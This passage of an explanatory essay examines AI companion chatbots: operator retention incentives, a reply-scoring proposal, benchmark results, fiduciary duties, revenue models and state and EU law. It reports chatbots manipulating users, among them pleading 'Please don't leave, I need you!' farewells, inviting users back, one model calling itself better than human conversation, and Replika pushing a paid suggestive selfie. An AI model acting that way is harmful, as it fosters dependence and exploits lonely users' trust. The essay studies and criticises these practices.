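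*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) considers how relationships with AI companions end. Human relationships fade or end as people move, quarrel or die, but a relationship with a companion can continue indefinitely. The paper quotes a Replika user who worried about what would happen to the companion if the two could no longer talk. One remedy it describes comes from Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s. Neglected Tamagotchis died, which upset the children who owned them, but some well-kept ones grew up, found a partner and left. An AI companion could likewise leave with a happy story.

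Much depends on who decides when the relationship ends. For a user who has decided to leave, having the companion go off on its travels is a kinder way to delete it. If the operator sends the companion away because it thinks the user has had enough, it is ending a relationship she values and using a fiction to manage her feelings about it.

Friction can be paternalistic in the same way. Knox and colleagues, like Frankfurt, distinguish what people want from what they want to want. A pause before each late-night reply may help a man who wishes he went to bed earlier, but it only gets in the way of a nurse talking on her break during a night shift. The app can't distinguish them by the time of day, so it has to ask users whether they want the pause. It could also let users remove such obstacles after a day's delay, so that the man could change his mind, but the change wouldn't take effect that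 night.

Nor is friction a sign of good faith. A cap on free messages is also friction, though its purpose is to sell subscriptions.

### Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation

Manir and Oates (2026), in *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*, set out a technical proposal in enough detail to examine. The name alludes to the way brain chemicals adjust the activity of neurons, but the core of the system resembles Chai's. It drafts five replies and shows the one with the highest score, U:

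U = 1.00 × autonomy − 1.00 × dependency − 1.25 × coercion + 0.35 × support

Four small language models, each trained on labelled examples of one quality, score replies from 1 to 5. Dependency is the risk that a reply encourages reliance on the chatbot, for instance by feeding a habit of seeking reassurance. Coercion is the risk that it applies pressure through fear or guilt. The formula therefore treats dependency as a property of a single reply, although people become dependent over time.

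With illustrative scores, the four drafts from the good-night example come out like this:

| Draft | Autonomy | Dependency | Coercion | Support | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Good night. Sleep well." | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2.80 |
| "Good night! I hope the early start goes smoothly." | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3.15 |
| "Sleep well. We can talk about work tomorrow." | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2.15 |
| "Good night! Did your colleague ever apologise, by the way?" | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | −1.10 |

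Manir and Oates set the weights by hand, and a one-point drop in dependency counts as much as a gain of almost three points in support. That is a moral judgement, and a lonely user might weigh the two differently.

The "care" in the name comes from a second component. The system keeps a profile of the user's goals, boundaries, preferences, vulnerability, commitments and current stress, along with a memory of earlier boundaries and promises. From these it computes a care signal, m, between 0 and 1, which is meant to track how vulnerable the user is. The signal then sets the temperature of one of the five drafts, which is how far the model strays from its most predictable wording:

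temperature = 0.90 − 0.40m

The temperature is 0.50 for the most vulnerable user and 0.90 for the least vulnerable. A lower temperature makes replies more predictable, but it does not in itself make them kinder or less controlling.

Manir and Oates generated 2,000 dialogues from templates, covering situations such as repeated requests for reassurance, overprotection and manipulative care. They used 1,400 of them to fine-tune a small open Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. They used another 200 to compare the full system with three alternatives: the fine-tuned model alone, the care-conditioned draft alone, and a model trained directly on pairs of replies to prefer the one with the higher U.

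| System | Autonomy | Dependency | Coercion | Support | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 3.791 | 2.327 | 2.053 | 3.615 | 0.162 |
| Care-conditioned draft alone | 3.760 | 2.396 | 2.224 | 3.615 | −0.150 |
| Trained on preferred replies | 3.793 | 2.299 | 1.931 | 3.608 | 0.342 |
| Full system | 3.811 | 2.301 | 1.891 | 3.615 | 0.412 |

The full system scores 0.25 higher than the fine-tuned model, and about four-fifths of that gain comes from lower coercion. Dependency barely falls, from 2.33 to 2.30, although Manir and Oates describe their goal as "support without dependency". On its own, the care-conditioned draft makes the results worse. The system still seems to need it, because choosing among drafts without the care signal scored only 0.025. That result is puzzling, since picking the best of several drafts shouldn't do worse than taking a single one unless the drafts were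 already poorer.

The evidence that people would notice an improvement is thin. The four models that choose the reply also grade it, so the system may have learned to produce replies that those models rate highly. One human rater compared 24 pairs of replies and preferred the full system in 14, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven more than half the time. Manir and Oates also used ten real emotional-support conversations, but ran only the plain fine-tuned model on them. The care signal correlates with vulnerability at 0.67. However, the sample profile in the paper gives the user's vulnerability as a number, so the network may partly be relying on that number, which nobody supplies in a real chat.

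Even a much larger simulation with invented users would leave the main question open, because it can't show whether the man would sleep more, ring his sister or go back to football over the next month. Keeping the profile is also risky. Character.AI's records include risk scores for users it had flagged, and a list of vulnerable people is valuable to anyone who wants to pressure them. If the sign in front of "dependency" were reversed, the same system would search for replies that increase it.

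### How current models score

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in October 2026, in 48,540 simulated conversations of up to six exchanges. One AI played the user, and another judged whether the model had shown a helpful behaviour or avoided a harmful one. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which each model did so. The psychological criteria include emotional health, agency and learning.

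| Model | Helpful, all | Harm avoided, all | Helpful, psychological | Harm avoided, psychological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 75.1 | 68.4 | 75.0 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9 | 66.3 | 74.3 | 55.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.0 | 63.6 | 73.0 | 54.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.5 | 59.8 | 70.9 | 51.5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.5 | 64.3 | 70.3 | 56.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 68.5 | 49.9 | 69.0 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 67.8 | 50.5 | 68.5 | 41.5 |
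| Gemma 4 31B | 63.4 | 38.7 | 64.4 | 31.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.7 | 39.5 | 63.5 | 30.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.2 | 29.8 | 59.4 | 23.6 |

The models differ far more in avoiding harm than in being helpful. On the criteria for emotional dependence, they avoided the harmful behaviour 35% of the time on average, and the best of them, Claude Sonnet 5, avoided it 59.7% of the time. They did worst on the behaviour in the good-night example, inviting the user to continue or come back, which they avoided in only 1.7% of conversations. But they did well at encouraging users to protect their boundaries and confide in people they trust (93.3%).

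One simulated user complained that her sister had responded to her stress with unwanted advice. Gemini 3.7 Flash at first distinguished its replies from human understanding, but when she pressed the comparison, it called itself a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation".

These percentages don't show how often such things happen in ordinary use, because the simulated users were told to provoke failures. Expert reviewers rated the pressure as significant or extreme in 71% of the conversations they sampled. The 1.7% also depends on what the judge counted. If "I'm here if you want to talk" counts as an invitation to return, many courteous farewells would fail. The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten models tested and came second, though outside experts agreed with its verdicts in 83% of the cases they reviewed. All ten were general models, not companion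 apps.

Other benchmarks differ in how they judge companionship. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon and colleagues) takes points off a chatbot that agrees to be a companion. Of the 25 models it covered, Anthropic's supported agency most overall but were the worst at leaving users' values alone, though the paper advises against treating its scores as a leaderboard. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) gave 368 prompts to four models, all now old, and each encouraged companionship more often than it maintained a boundary. *CompanionBench* (2026), which runs in Chinese and English, grades how well a chatbot does as a companion, including whether it gives real support, for instance by knowing when to challenge the user, or only sounds warm. Models built for role-play scored near the bottom.

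### Measuring success without engagement

Benchmarks score what a chatbot writes, but Kirk and colleagues argue that safety research must also study real people. An operator could start by checking its logs for how often a user's goodbye ends the conversation. It could also ask users the next morning whether they were glad they had stayed and whether they had kept to the limits they set for themselves. Finding out whether heavy users can take a week off when they want to would be harder but more informative. That test is close to the criterion for harmful dependence that Campos-Castillo and colleagues propose.

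Operators already run A/B tests, so adding a question to one would take little extra work. The answers need careful interpretation, though, because people rate flattering chatbots highly and users who have left don't answer. Asking outside the chat, some hours later, would at least separate users' judgement from the mood of the conversation. The test also has to run for weeks, unlike Chai's twelve-hour tests.

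### Which designs would an operator keep?

An operator may drop any design that reduces its revenue, or keep the feature but weaken it, as with the large "Keep chatting" button on ChatGPT's break reminder. Minion has an advantage because it runs in the user's browser and doesn't need the operator's permission, but an operator could disable Minion by changing its own web pages.

The same design can raise profit under one revenue model and lower it under another. Suppose a plain good night cuts a user's messages by a fifth and changes nothing else. In the earlier subscription example, this saves $1.20 a month in computing and, at 5% churn, raises the subscriber's lifetime value from $180 to $204. In the advertising example, it reduces monthly earnings from $3 to $2.40 and the user's lifetime value from $60 to $48.

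Helping users find companionship elsewhere is harder to reconcile with either model. If a chatbot succeeds and churn rises from 5% to 6% as a result, a subscriber's lifetime value to the operator falls from $180 to $150.

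## Which duties, revenue models and owners would reduce the conflict?

An operator that loses $30 when its chatbot helps a subscriber find friends has little reason to build a chatbot that helps people find friends. The law could require the operator to put its users' interests first, as it requires trustees to do for their beneficiaries. Alternatively, the revenue could come from someone who gains when users do well, or the chatbot could be owned by an organization that doesn't seek profit.

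### Why an operator might owe its users loyalty

A fiduciary, such as a trustee, lawyer or doctor, must act loyally and carefully for someone who depends on their power or judgement. Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that a company running a chatbot that people use for months is in the same position.

The argument starts from three features of the relationship. The operator makes decisions that affect users' mental health, time and attention. Users can't protect themselves, because they can't inspect the training data or the reward model. They also rely on the operator more as they confide more. Lange doesn't think such power alone makes the operator a fiduciary, since employers have power over their staff without being their fiduciaries. A fiduciary has also undertaken, explicitly or implicitly, to act in the other person's interest, and the other person reasonably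 relies on that commitment.

On this account, an operator undertakes to act for its users by the way it designs the product. A companion that remembers a man's divorce and asks how he is sleeping presents itself as acting for him. Fiduciary law typically holds people to such undertakings even where a contract disclaims them, so a disclaimer in the terms of service wouldn't cancel this one. The same would apply to a general-purpose assistant that someone has used for months and told a lot about themselves, though Lange expects more of a companion.

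Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, similarly concludes that a company that makes a chatbot talk like a trusted adviser should accept an adviser's responsibilities. Erickson answers the objection that nobody expects loyalty from a hammer by noting that a hammer doesn't give personal advice and that the duty would in any case fall on the company.

The undertaking to act in the user's interests is the weakest step in the argument. It is easy to find in Replika's slogan, "the AI companion who cares", but harder to find in a role-play app where a user picks a jealous villain who doesn't pretend to have her interests at heart.

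### The four duties

| Duty | What it requires | What it would mean for a support chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Not putting one's own interests, or a third party's, above the user's | Not choosing replies because they keep people paying |
| Care | Making informed decisions, and finding out what one needs to know | Looking for harms that build up over months |
| Good faith | Using power only for purposes that fit the relationship | Not remaking a companion to suit the operator's idea of a good life |
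| Candour | Telling users what they need to know to protect themselves | Announcing changes early, with reasons, and promising only what the operator will keep up |

A duty of loyalty allows an operator to make a profit. But an operator can breach the duty without harming anyone, just as a trustee does wrong by investing trust money in a business she profits from, even if the investment does well. An operator that trained its AI on retention therefore couldn't defend itself by showing that its users felt fine.

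An operator's duty of care includes a duty to know how its service affects users. A user who reads one conversation at a time can't see a slow change over several months, but the operator's records might show it. Lange says an operator may encrypt chats to protect privacy, but not to avoid learning what it ought to know. Lange concedes that monitoring gives the operator more power over users. Character.AI's sale also shows that the records can outlast the company that promised to guard them.

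The duty of good faith restrains well-meaning operators. Lange imagines an operator that makes its assistant push back more often because the operator believes this is better for people. It announces the change in advance and expects to lose engagement. It has been loyal, careful and candid, but it has still acted on a view of the good life that its users never agreed to. Lange would require the operator to justify the change more fully and consider a setting that lets users choose. Changes made to obey the law, prevent abuse or protect minors would be exempt if that is the real reason for them.

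### An operator that trains on retention

Lange distinguishes three kinds of measures an operator might train on. Loyalty requires training on signs that users benefit. Training on satisfaction is at first a question of competence, because satisfaction is an imperfect sign of benefit. It becomes disloyal if the operator knows the measure is misleading and keeps it because a better one would reduce engagement. Training on retention or revenue is a conflict of interest from the start.

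Chai trained its reward models so that more users would still be there after thirty days. Fiduciary law would give a company in that position three options, in order:

1. **Eliminate the conflict.** The operator would have to stop gaining from retention, which a subscription business can't do without changing how it earns money.
2. **Neutralise it.** The operator keeps its interest in retention but shields decisions about the chatbot from it. Lange suggests separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that design the chatbot, independent review of training, records of why each decision was made, and a named person who answers for it.
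3. **Cease.** If neither is possible, the conflicted activity has to stop.

Neutralising, under Lange's scheme, would have changed how OpenAI decided whether to release the flattering GPT-4o update. The people deciding wouldn't have weighed how well the update had done on return visits, and a reviewer could later have read their reasons.

Lange doubts that neutralising can fully work for chatbots. A client can judge a financial adviser's advice separately from the adviser's commission, but a model trained to retain users has the operator's interest built into its replies. If current methods can't separate that interest from the replies, Lange argues, the operator must stop, but Lange doesn't say whether that means stopping the training or the whole service. Stopping only the training makes more sense, because closing every companion app that depends on subscriptions would take away something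 many users value.

Chai's own tests suggest that this would be affordable, since rewarding only replies that users accepted retained almost as many people. But if Chai chose that measure because it retained users, the conflict would still exist, in the choice of measure rather than in the training.

Erickson offers a different set of options, saying that a chatbot with a conflict should disclose it, eliminate it or decline to answer. These options suit occasional conflicts. If payday lenders had funded a chatbot's operator, for example, the chatbot could disclose this when a user asked about business loans. But an interest in retaining users affects every reply, so users would soon ignore the disclosure, and a chatbot that declined to answer whenever it had a conflict could not answer anything.

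### Objections to a fiduciary duty

In 2019 the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised Jack Balkin's broader proposal to treat digital platforms as fiduciaries for their users. One of their concerns was that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, and they can't put both shareholders and users first. With emotionally supportive AI, the two groups' interests conflict because shareholders gain when lonely users keep paying. The usual reply is that directors may pursue profit only within the law. A hospital's shareholders can't demand needless operations, and a law requiring loyalty to users would limit directors in the same way. This reply deals better with directors' legal duties than with the practical pressure on employees. Unlike a surgeon told to operate needlessly, an engineer told to raise retention has no licence to lose and no professional body to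 appeal to.

Critics can also say that "best interests" is too vague to follow. Erickson suggests that if a user asks for the best vape, a fiduciary chatbot could answer and mention the risks. In harder cases, the right response would depend on how severe and likely the harm was and whom it affected, and it might differ between cultures. But the duty of loyalty is less vague than it seems, because it rules out a motive. Even if we don't know whether the man should go to bed at 23:30, we know that the operator shouldn't decide based on what keeps him subscribed. The duty of care is harder to define. Lange proposes that independent reviewers with access to the operator's data and cost estimates judge its claims about how much monitoring it can afford.

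Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, would make the standard more concrete by treating the law of human agents as a list of goals for software to meet. They find that current methods of aligning models do not address loyalty or conflicts of interest, and want developers to include both. Their examples are AI agents that carry out tasks such as booking a trip. An agent that books a worse hotel because the hotel pays its maker is plainly disloyal, but it is harder to define when an emotionally supportive AI's remark about a user's sister would be disloyal.

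Enforcement is a more serious problem, because a user can't detect disloyal training from a single reply. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, warns that monitoring and penalties may not work on AI agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. This matters less if the duty falls on the operator, because people choose what to train the AI on and usually record those choices. But Lange's measures are mostly structures inside the company, and Lange admits that an operator could adopt them for show and leave the conflict unchanged.

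Courts could add a penalty, since they traditionally make a disloyal fiduciary hand over the profit from the breach, even if no one suffered a loss. An operator's A/B tests would help estimate that profit. If retention training keeps 13 users when 10 would have stayed without it, roughly 23% of what those 13 pay comes from the training.

Finally, an operator may have millions of users who want different things. Some of ChatGPT's users wanted GPT-4o back, while others may have been better off without it. Pension trustees owe loyalty to thousands of people, but those people mostly want the same thing, a secure pension. Lange leaves conflicts between users for later work. Loyalty mainly stops the operator from favouring itself, though, and it can do that for all users at once, so the problem is smaller than it seems. Settings can often accommodate users who want different things. An operator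 that has to choose between users should at least consider more than the average user.

### Keeping commerce out of intimate conversation

A narrower rule that would be easier to check is a firm separation between commercial and non-commercial conversation, which Figueroa (2026) argues for in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*. People interpret a message by its setting. They expect sales pitches on a shopping site, but they look to a companion for comfort or understanding. If a user says she feels ugly and the companion recommends a face cream, she will mistake the sales pitch for concern, even though everything it says about the cream may be true.

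Figueroa compares this to Joe Camel, the cartoon character that advertised cigarettes in the United States until the 1990s. Regulators objected to a sales pitch that looked like children's entertainment.

A companion chatbot can overstep quickly. The law scholar Claire Boine downloaded Replika and set it to friendship mode. Within three minutes and sixteen messages, the chatbot wrote that it missed Boine and offered to send a selfie. The picture was suggestive and blurred, and Boine needed a subscription to see it clearly.

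Figueroa wants legislators to ban advertising that operators embed in the dialogue or attribute to the chatbot's persona. Each sale may cost a user little, but the sums add up across millions of people, and users can no longer tell when the chatbot is trying to sell them something. Figueroa thinks companion apps have not yet fully adopted such advertising, so a ban now would take effect before their business depends on it.

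The proposal needs tightening in two places. Figueroa sometimes objects to undisclosed promotion and sometimes to any advertising within the dialogue. Disclosure alone would not be enough, because a companion could say "My sponsor makes a mattress that I think would help you" and still exploit the user's trust. A complete ban on advertising in the persona's voice would be clearer. The ban would also need to cover the operator's own products, since the blurred selfie, the best example, advertised Replika itself. Operators could still list their prices on a separate screen, and the companion could still give an unpaid recommendation to a user who asked for a mattress.

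Even the tightened rule would not restrict retention training. An operator that sells nothing in the conversation could still train the chatbot to prolong it.

### Operators that refuse ads and operators that carry them

Some operators have set their own limits. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* announced that Claude would stay free of ads, including sponsored links beside conversations and paid product placement within them. It gives the example of a user who can't sleep. An assistant without ads would look for the cause, while one with ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic argues that even ads separate from the answers would reward an operator for longer and more frequent use, when the most useful conversation may be short.

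The policy appeared to hold when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no ad tier or sponsored answers in the filing of 26 October. Revenue for the first half of 2026 came from subscriptions and from customers who pay by usage. But the policy is voluntary, and Anthropic promises only to explain itself if it needs to revisit its approach. It has also had public shareholders since 19 November, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

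Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* notes that Microsoft's Copilot carried ads before ChatGPT did. OpenAI's policy of keeping ads below the answers would comply with a ban on advertising in the chatbot's own voice. Figueroa's wider objection to using intimate conversations to choose ads would still apply, because OpenAI matches ads to the conversation's topic and may draw on past chats.

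Refusing ads keeps advertisers out of the conversation and removes the incentive they create to make it longer. A subscription business still has an interest in return visits, because it needs people to renew. In the October 2026 simulations, OpenAI's two models avoided harmful behaviour somewhat more often overall than Anthropic's, which isn't what the companies' ad policies might suggest. Claude Sonnet 5 did best on emotional dependence, however. The simulations didn't cover ads and can't isolate the effect of revenue.

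Ads also fund access for people who can't afford a subscription. Anthropic funds its free tier from other revenue and says it may offer cheaper subscriptions. But an operator that serves mostly lonely people on low incomes has no business customers to cover the cost, so without ads, some users may have no chatbot at all.

### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic, like the company behind Flourish, is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the directors' resulting duty to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

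A few benefit corporations have survived on the stock market. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) lists the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade among them. All are much smaller than the AI companies. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor, uses the sale of Twitter to explain how the form can help. Twitter's directors would have had to accept such a high offer even if they thought Elon Musk was the wrong owner, whereas a benefit corporation's directors could have considered more than the price.

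The public benefit corporation form gives little protection to someone confiding in a chatbot. Anthropic says that the form permits directors to balance other interests but doesn't make them directly accountable to anyone except shareholders. A duty to balance interests is also weaker than a duty of loyalty, and humanity's long-term benefit is not the same as an individual user's interests, such as a good night's sleep. Nor does the form rule out advertising, since OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation and carries ads.

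Anthropic has an additional safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and can elect a majority of the board. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. Before the public filing, Fortune (2026) reported that a large enough majority of investors could terminate the Trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Users have no vote on these matters. The political scientist Sarah Kreps told the Associated Press (via ABC News) that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly.

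### Payment for outcomes

A health system or insurer could pay an operator when users get better. As an illustration, suppose an insurer pays $120 for each user whose depression score has fallen by a set amount after three months, and nothing for use. If computing costs $6 per user a month and 40% of users improve, the operator earns an average of $48 per user and spends $18, leaving $30. Raising the share who improve to 50% adds $12 per user, while keeping the man up past 23:30 only adds to the computing bill.

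The operator can also earn more by recruiting people who would have recovered anyway. If 30% of these users would have improved without help, the insurer spends three-quarters of its money on recoveries that the chatbot didn't cause. The insurer would need a comparison group to find that out. A depression score can't show whether someone has given up Thursday football against his own better judgement. A person who is lonely but not ill has no diagnosis that an insurer would cover.

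Woebot, the best-known company to try the medical route, closed its app on 30 June 2025, after about 1.5 million people had used it. The psychologist Alison Darcy launched the app in 2017 to teach exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy through mostly scripted replies. In its later years, people reached it largely through employers and health providers. Darcy told the health news site STAT that the app closed mainly because of the cost and difficulty of meeting the US Food and Drug Administration's requirements.

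Woebot's closure is weak evidence about payment for outcomes, because selling to institutions isn't the same as being paid for each recovery. It does show a disadvantage of seeking medical approval, since a rival that calls itself a companion avoids much of that expense. There is no good evidence on the payment model itself. Getting it would require a trial that compared similar chatbots with different revenue models and followed users for months.

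### Charities, public bodies and cooperatives

A charity has no shareholders, but it still has costs to cut and data that others want. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, withdrew its chatbot Tessa after it gave users advice on losing weight, just as the charity was closing its human helpline. A private company supplied the software, so the charity didn't fully control what Tessa told people. Crisis Text Line, a charity whose volunteers answer people in distress, shared anonymised conversation data with a for-profit company it had founded, and stopped in 2022 after press reports. Neither case involved an attempt to keep people talking. This is some evidence that charities lack that motive, though two cases can't establish it.

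Governments have mostly bought chatbots rather than run them. Since 2022, New York State's Office for the Aging has given older people the companion made by Intuition Robotics. Users don't pay, so the company has no reason to press them for money, but it needs the state to renew the contract. When the agency reported on the first year, it presented more than 30 interactions a day as a success. A public buyer can therefore recreate the incentive to maximize use that it was meant to remove. State ownership would also give a government access to what people confide, and some users would trust it less than a company.

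In a cooperative, users would own the chatbot and could vote on updates, prices and what happens to their chats. That would give them a say in changes like those that Replika's and ChatGPT's users could only protest against. But current users might vote to keep a version that flatters them. No cooperative seems to have run an emotional support chatbot long enough to judge.

Character.AI's accounts give a rough idea of what a cooperative would cost to run. In August 2026 the company spent about $14 million and had 12 million monthly users, so a little under $1.20 from each would have covered that month's spending. Only about 2% of them subscribed, and a cooperative would have to persuade far more people to pay, even if it charged each of them much less.

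### Models on the user's own device

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so that anyone can run a copy. A user who runs her companion at home has no operator, so nobody earns more if she stays up late talking to it, and nobody else can retire it or sell her chats. Lange's fiduciary account doesn't necessarily cover this case, and it leaves open whether the original developer would still owe her anything.

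A user who runs a model on her own computer gives up some quality. A well-equipped home computer can hold a model with about 30 billion parameters, which takes up about 15 gigabytes of memory when compressed to four bits per parameter. In the October 2026 simulations, two models of roughly that size, Qwen3.8 27B and Gemma 4 31B, avoided harmful behaviour much less often than the best model tested. A model keeps the behaviour it learned in training even when no operator earns revenue from it.

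No one would notice if she were in danger either, unless she had set the software up to alert a friend. Installing the software takes some skill, and if a company installs it for her and keeps control of updates, she has an operator again. Some users do manage alone, including two of the companion users Eom and colleagues interviewed, but there is little evidence on how such users fare over time.

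The man might still get a question about his colleague at 23:30 from a model he runs at home. He could add an instruction to let him go after 23:00, and although the model might not always follow it, no update would remove the instruction.

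## What does the law require of operators?

The law sets some limits on how a company's chatbot may keep a user talking, but the clearest ones protect children, and most of those have yet to take effect. Suppose a fifteen-year-old girl sends the same good-night message as the man, and the chatbot answers both of them, "Please don't leave, I need you!" Oregon and Washington will forbid that reply to the girl from January 2027, and California probably will from July. The man has to rely mostly on general consumer law.

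### Which chatbots count as companions

Under New York's three-part test, which Rijo sets out, a companion keeps information between sessions, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. Oregon's test is similar. California and Washington instead base their definitions on what a system is able to do, such as sustain a relationship over many conversations. The lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude in *Adam's Law* that California's definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. That matters because far more people confide in ChatGPT than in a companion app.

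Under New York's test, an operator that stopped its chatbot from asking unprompted questions, such as the one about the man's colleague, could argue that it no longer runs a companion. If that argument succeeded, the operator would also escape the state's rules on suicidal users.

### Disclosure and crisis response

The rules on disclosure and crises protect both adults and children. Since 5 November 2025, operators in New York have had to tell users that they are not talking to a human. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (Public.Law, 2025) requires this notice at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and every three hours if the conversation continues. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations (Mitrani, *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*).

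California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires operators to give notice that a chatbot is an AI only if a reasonable person would mistake it for a human. Washington will require this notice every three hours, regardless of what the user believes.

All four states also require operators to look for signs of suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) compares three of the laws. Oregon's operators must also plan what the chatbot does if the user keeps expressing such thoughts after the referral, and Washington's must also look for eating disorders. Under *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025), anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

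None of these requirements helps the man at 23:30, because he is not in crisis and already knows he is talking to software. The people who wrote back to Jessie in the farewell experiments knew that too.

### California's rules for children

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much stricter law on 10 September 2026. Legislators named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT. The law passed 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. OpenAI supported the law, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*.

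For users under 18, an operator must by default turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, though the memory rule is somewhat looser from age 16. It must also limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. The full text is in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from:

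- discouraging a child from taking breaks, or suggesting that she needs to return often
- claiming to have emotions
- flattering her excessively
- presenting purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going
- encouraging her to rely on it for emotional support

The ban on encouraging reliance is broad. A chatbot may presumably still comfort a girl after a quarrel, but an operator can hardly market it to teenagers as a source of comfort.

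An operator must either determine each user's age or treat everyone as a child. If it treats everyone as a child, the man gets the same protection as the girl, but also a two-hour daily limit he didn't choose. Most operators will probably check his age instead. An operator that identifies and excludes minors avoids nearly all the other duties, so some may do that and change nothing for adults.

The timetable seems to leave a six-month gap. SB 243 now requires break reminders every three hours for users the operator knows are minors, and measures against sexually explicit material. Adam's Law removes those rules when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its own design rules don't start until 1 July 2027.

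The law also exempts operators with under $500 million in annual revenue from independent audits until 2032. Larger operators must complete their first audits by 2029. Character.AI earned $5.3 million in its best month, so a company of that size would qualify for the exemption.

### The reply to "good night"

The table shows whom each state law protects from the pleading reply.

| Law | Whom it protects from the reply | From | Cost of a violation |
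|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | Nobody | – | – |
| California, SB 243 | Nobody | – | – |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | Users the operator knows or has reason to believe are minors | 1 January 2027 | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| Washington, HB 2225 | Known minors, and users of chatbots directed to minors | 1 January 2027 | Penalties and private suits under the state's consumer protection act |
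| California, Adam's Law | Users under 18, and adults if the operator does not determine ages | 1 July 2027 | Up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, or $15,000 if intentional |

Oregon's and Washington's laws describe this case almost word for word. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) lists "simulating feelings of emotional distress, loneliness, guilt, or abandonment" when a minor signals that she wants to stop. Oregon's law also covers attempts to arouse her sympathy. Adam's Law has no clause on farewells, but it does cover claiming an emotion, as "I need you" does, and discouraging a break, as "Please don't leave" does.

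All three states require operators to take reasonable measures, so a single stray reply would not necessarily break the law. The girl might also struggle to sue. Washington's consumer protection act lets private individuals recover only for injury to their business or property, which would cover money she spent on the app but not lost sleep. The state's attorney general can seek penalties without showing such an injury. Under Adam's Law, she would have to show actual harm, and emotional harm would count only if the distress was serious.

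These laws most clearly cover the tactics that operators have least reason to use. In the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, pleading made people more likely to say they would quit, while the more effective "one more thing" reply did not. That reply appeals to curiosity and expresses neither guilt nor loneliness. Washington's list of examples is not exhaustive, so a court there could still decide that the reply is a manipulative way to prolong an emotional relationship. That case would be harder to make in Oregon.

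### Manipulation under European law

The EU's AI Act protects adults as well. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique materially distorts a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must also take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and significant harm must result or be reasonably likely. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

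Half an hour of lost sleep would not meet the last condition, but a year of late nights might, because the Act's preamble includes harm that accumulates over time. A regulator would still have to link that harm to the chatbot's technique. The Act also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, but it is doubtful whether loneliness after a divorce qualifies.

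Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027) argue in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* that the Act fits companion chatbots badly because a user may become vulnerable through the conversations themselves, so nobody could have identified the vulnerability when the relationship began. They call for a theory of harm specific to companions and more attention to how firms make money from intimacy.

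An older European law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, may help the man more. It restricts practices that distort consumers' decisions about a product, and the European Commission's 2021 guidance counts continuing to use a service as such a decision. An authority could argue that pleading with a user who says goodbye distorts that decision, and it would not have to prove significant harm.

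The Commission also plans to propose a Digital Fairness Act at the end of 2026, which would deal with dark patterns and addictive design. The proposal will not bind operators until the European Parliament and the member states have agreed on a text, which often takes years.

### China's terms on dependence and leaving

China's Interim Measures, in force since 15 July 2026, prohibit operators from inducing emotional dependence in users of any age. They also ban virtual partners and virtual relatives for minors, according to Yuan and colleagues. Operators must intervene when a user appears to be at risk, let users copy their data, give notice before closing a service, and provide a way to appeal. The Measures do not prescribe one procedure for closing a service, which is partly why users' experiences in July differed so much between apps.

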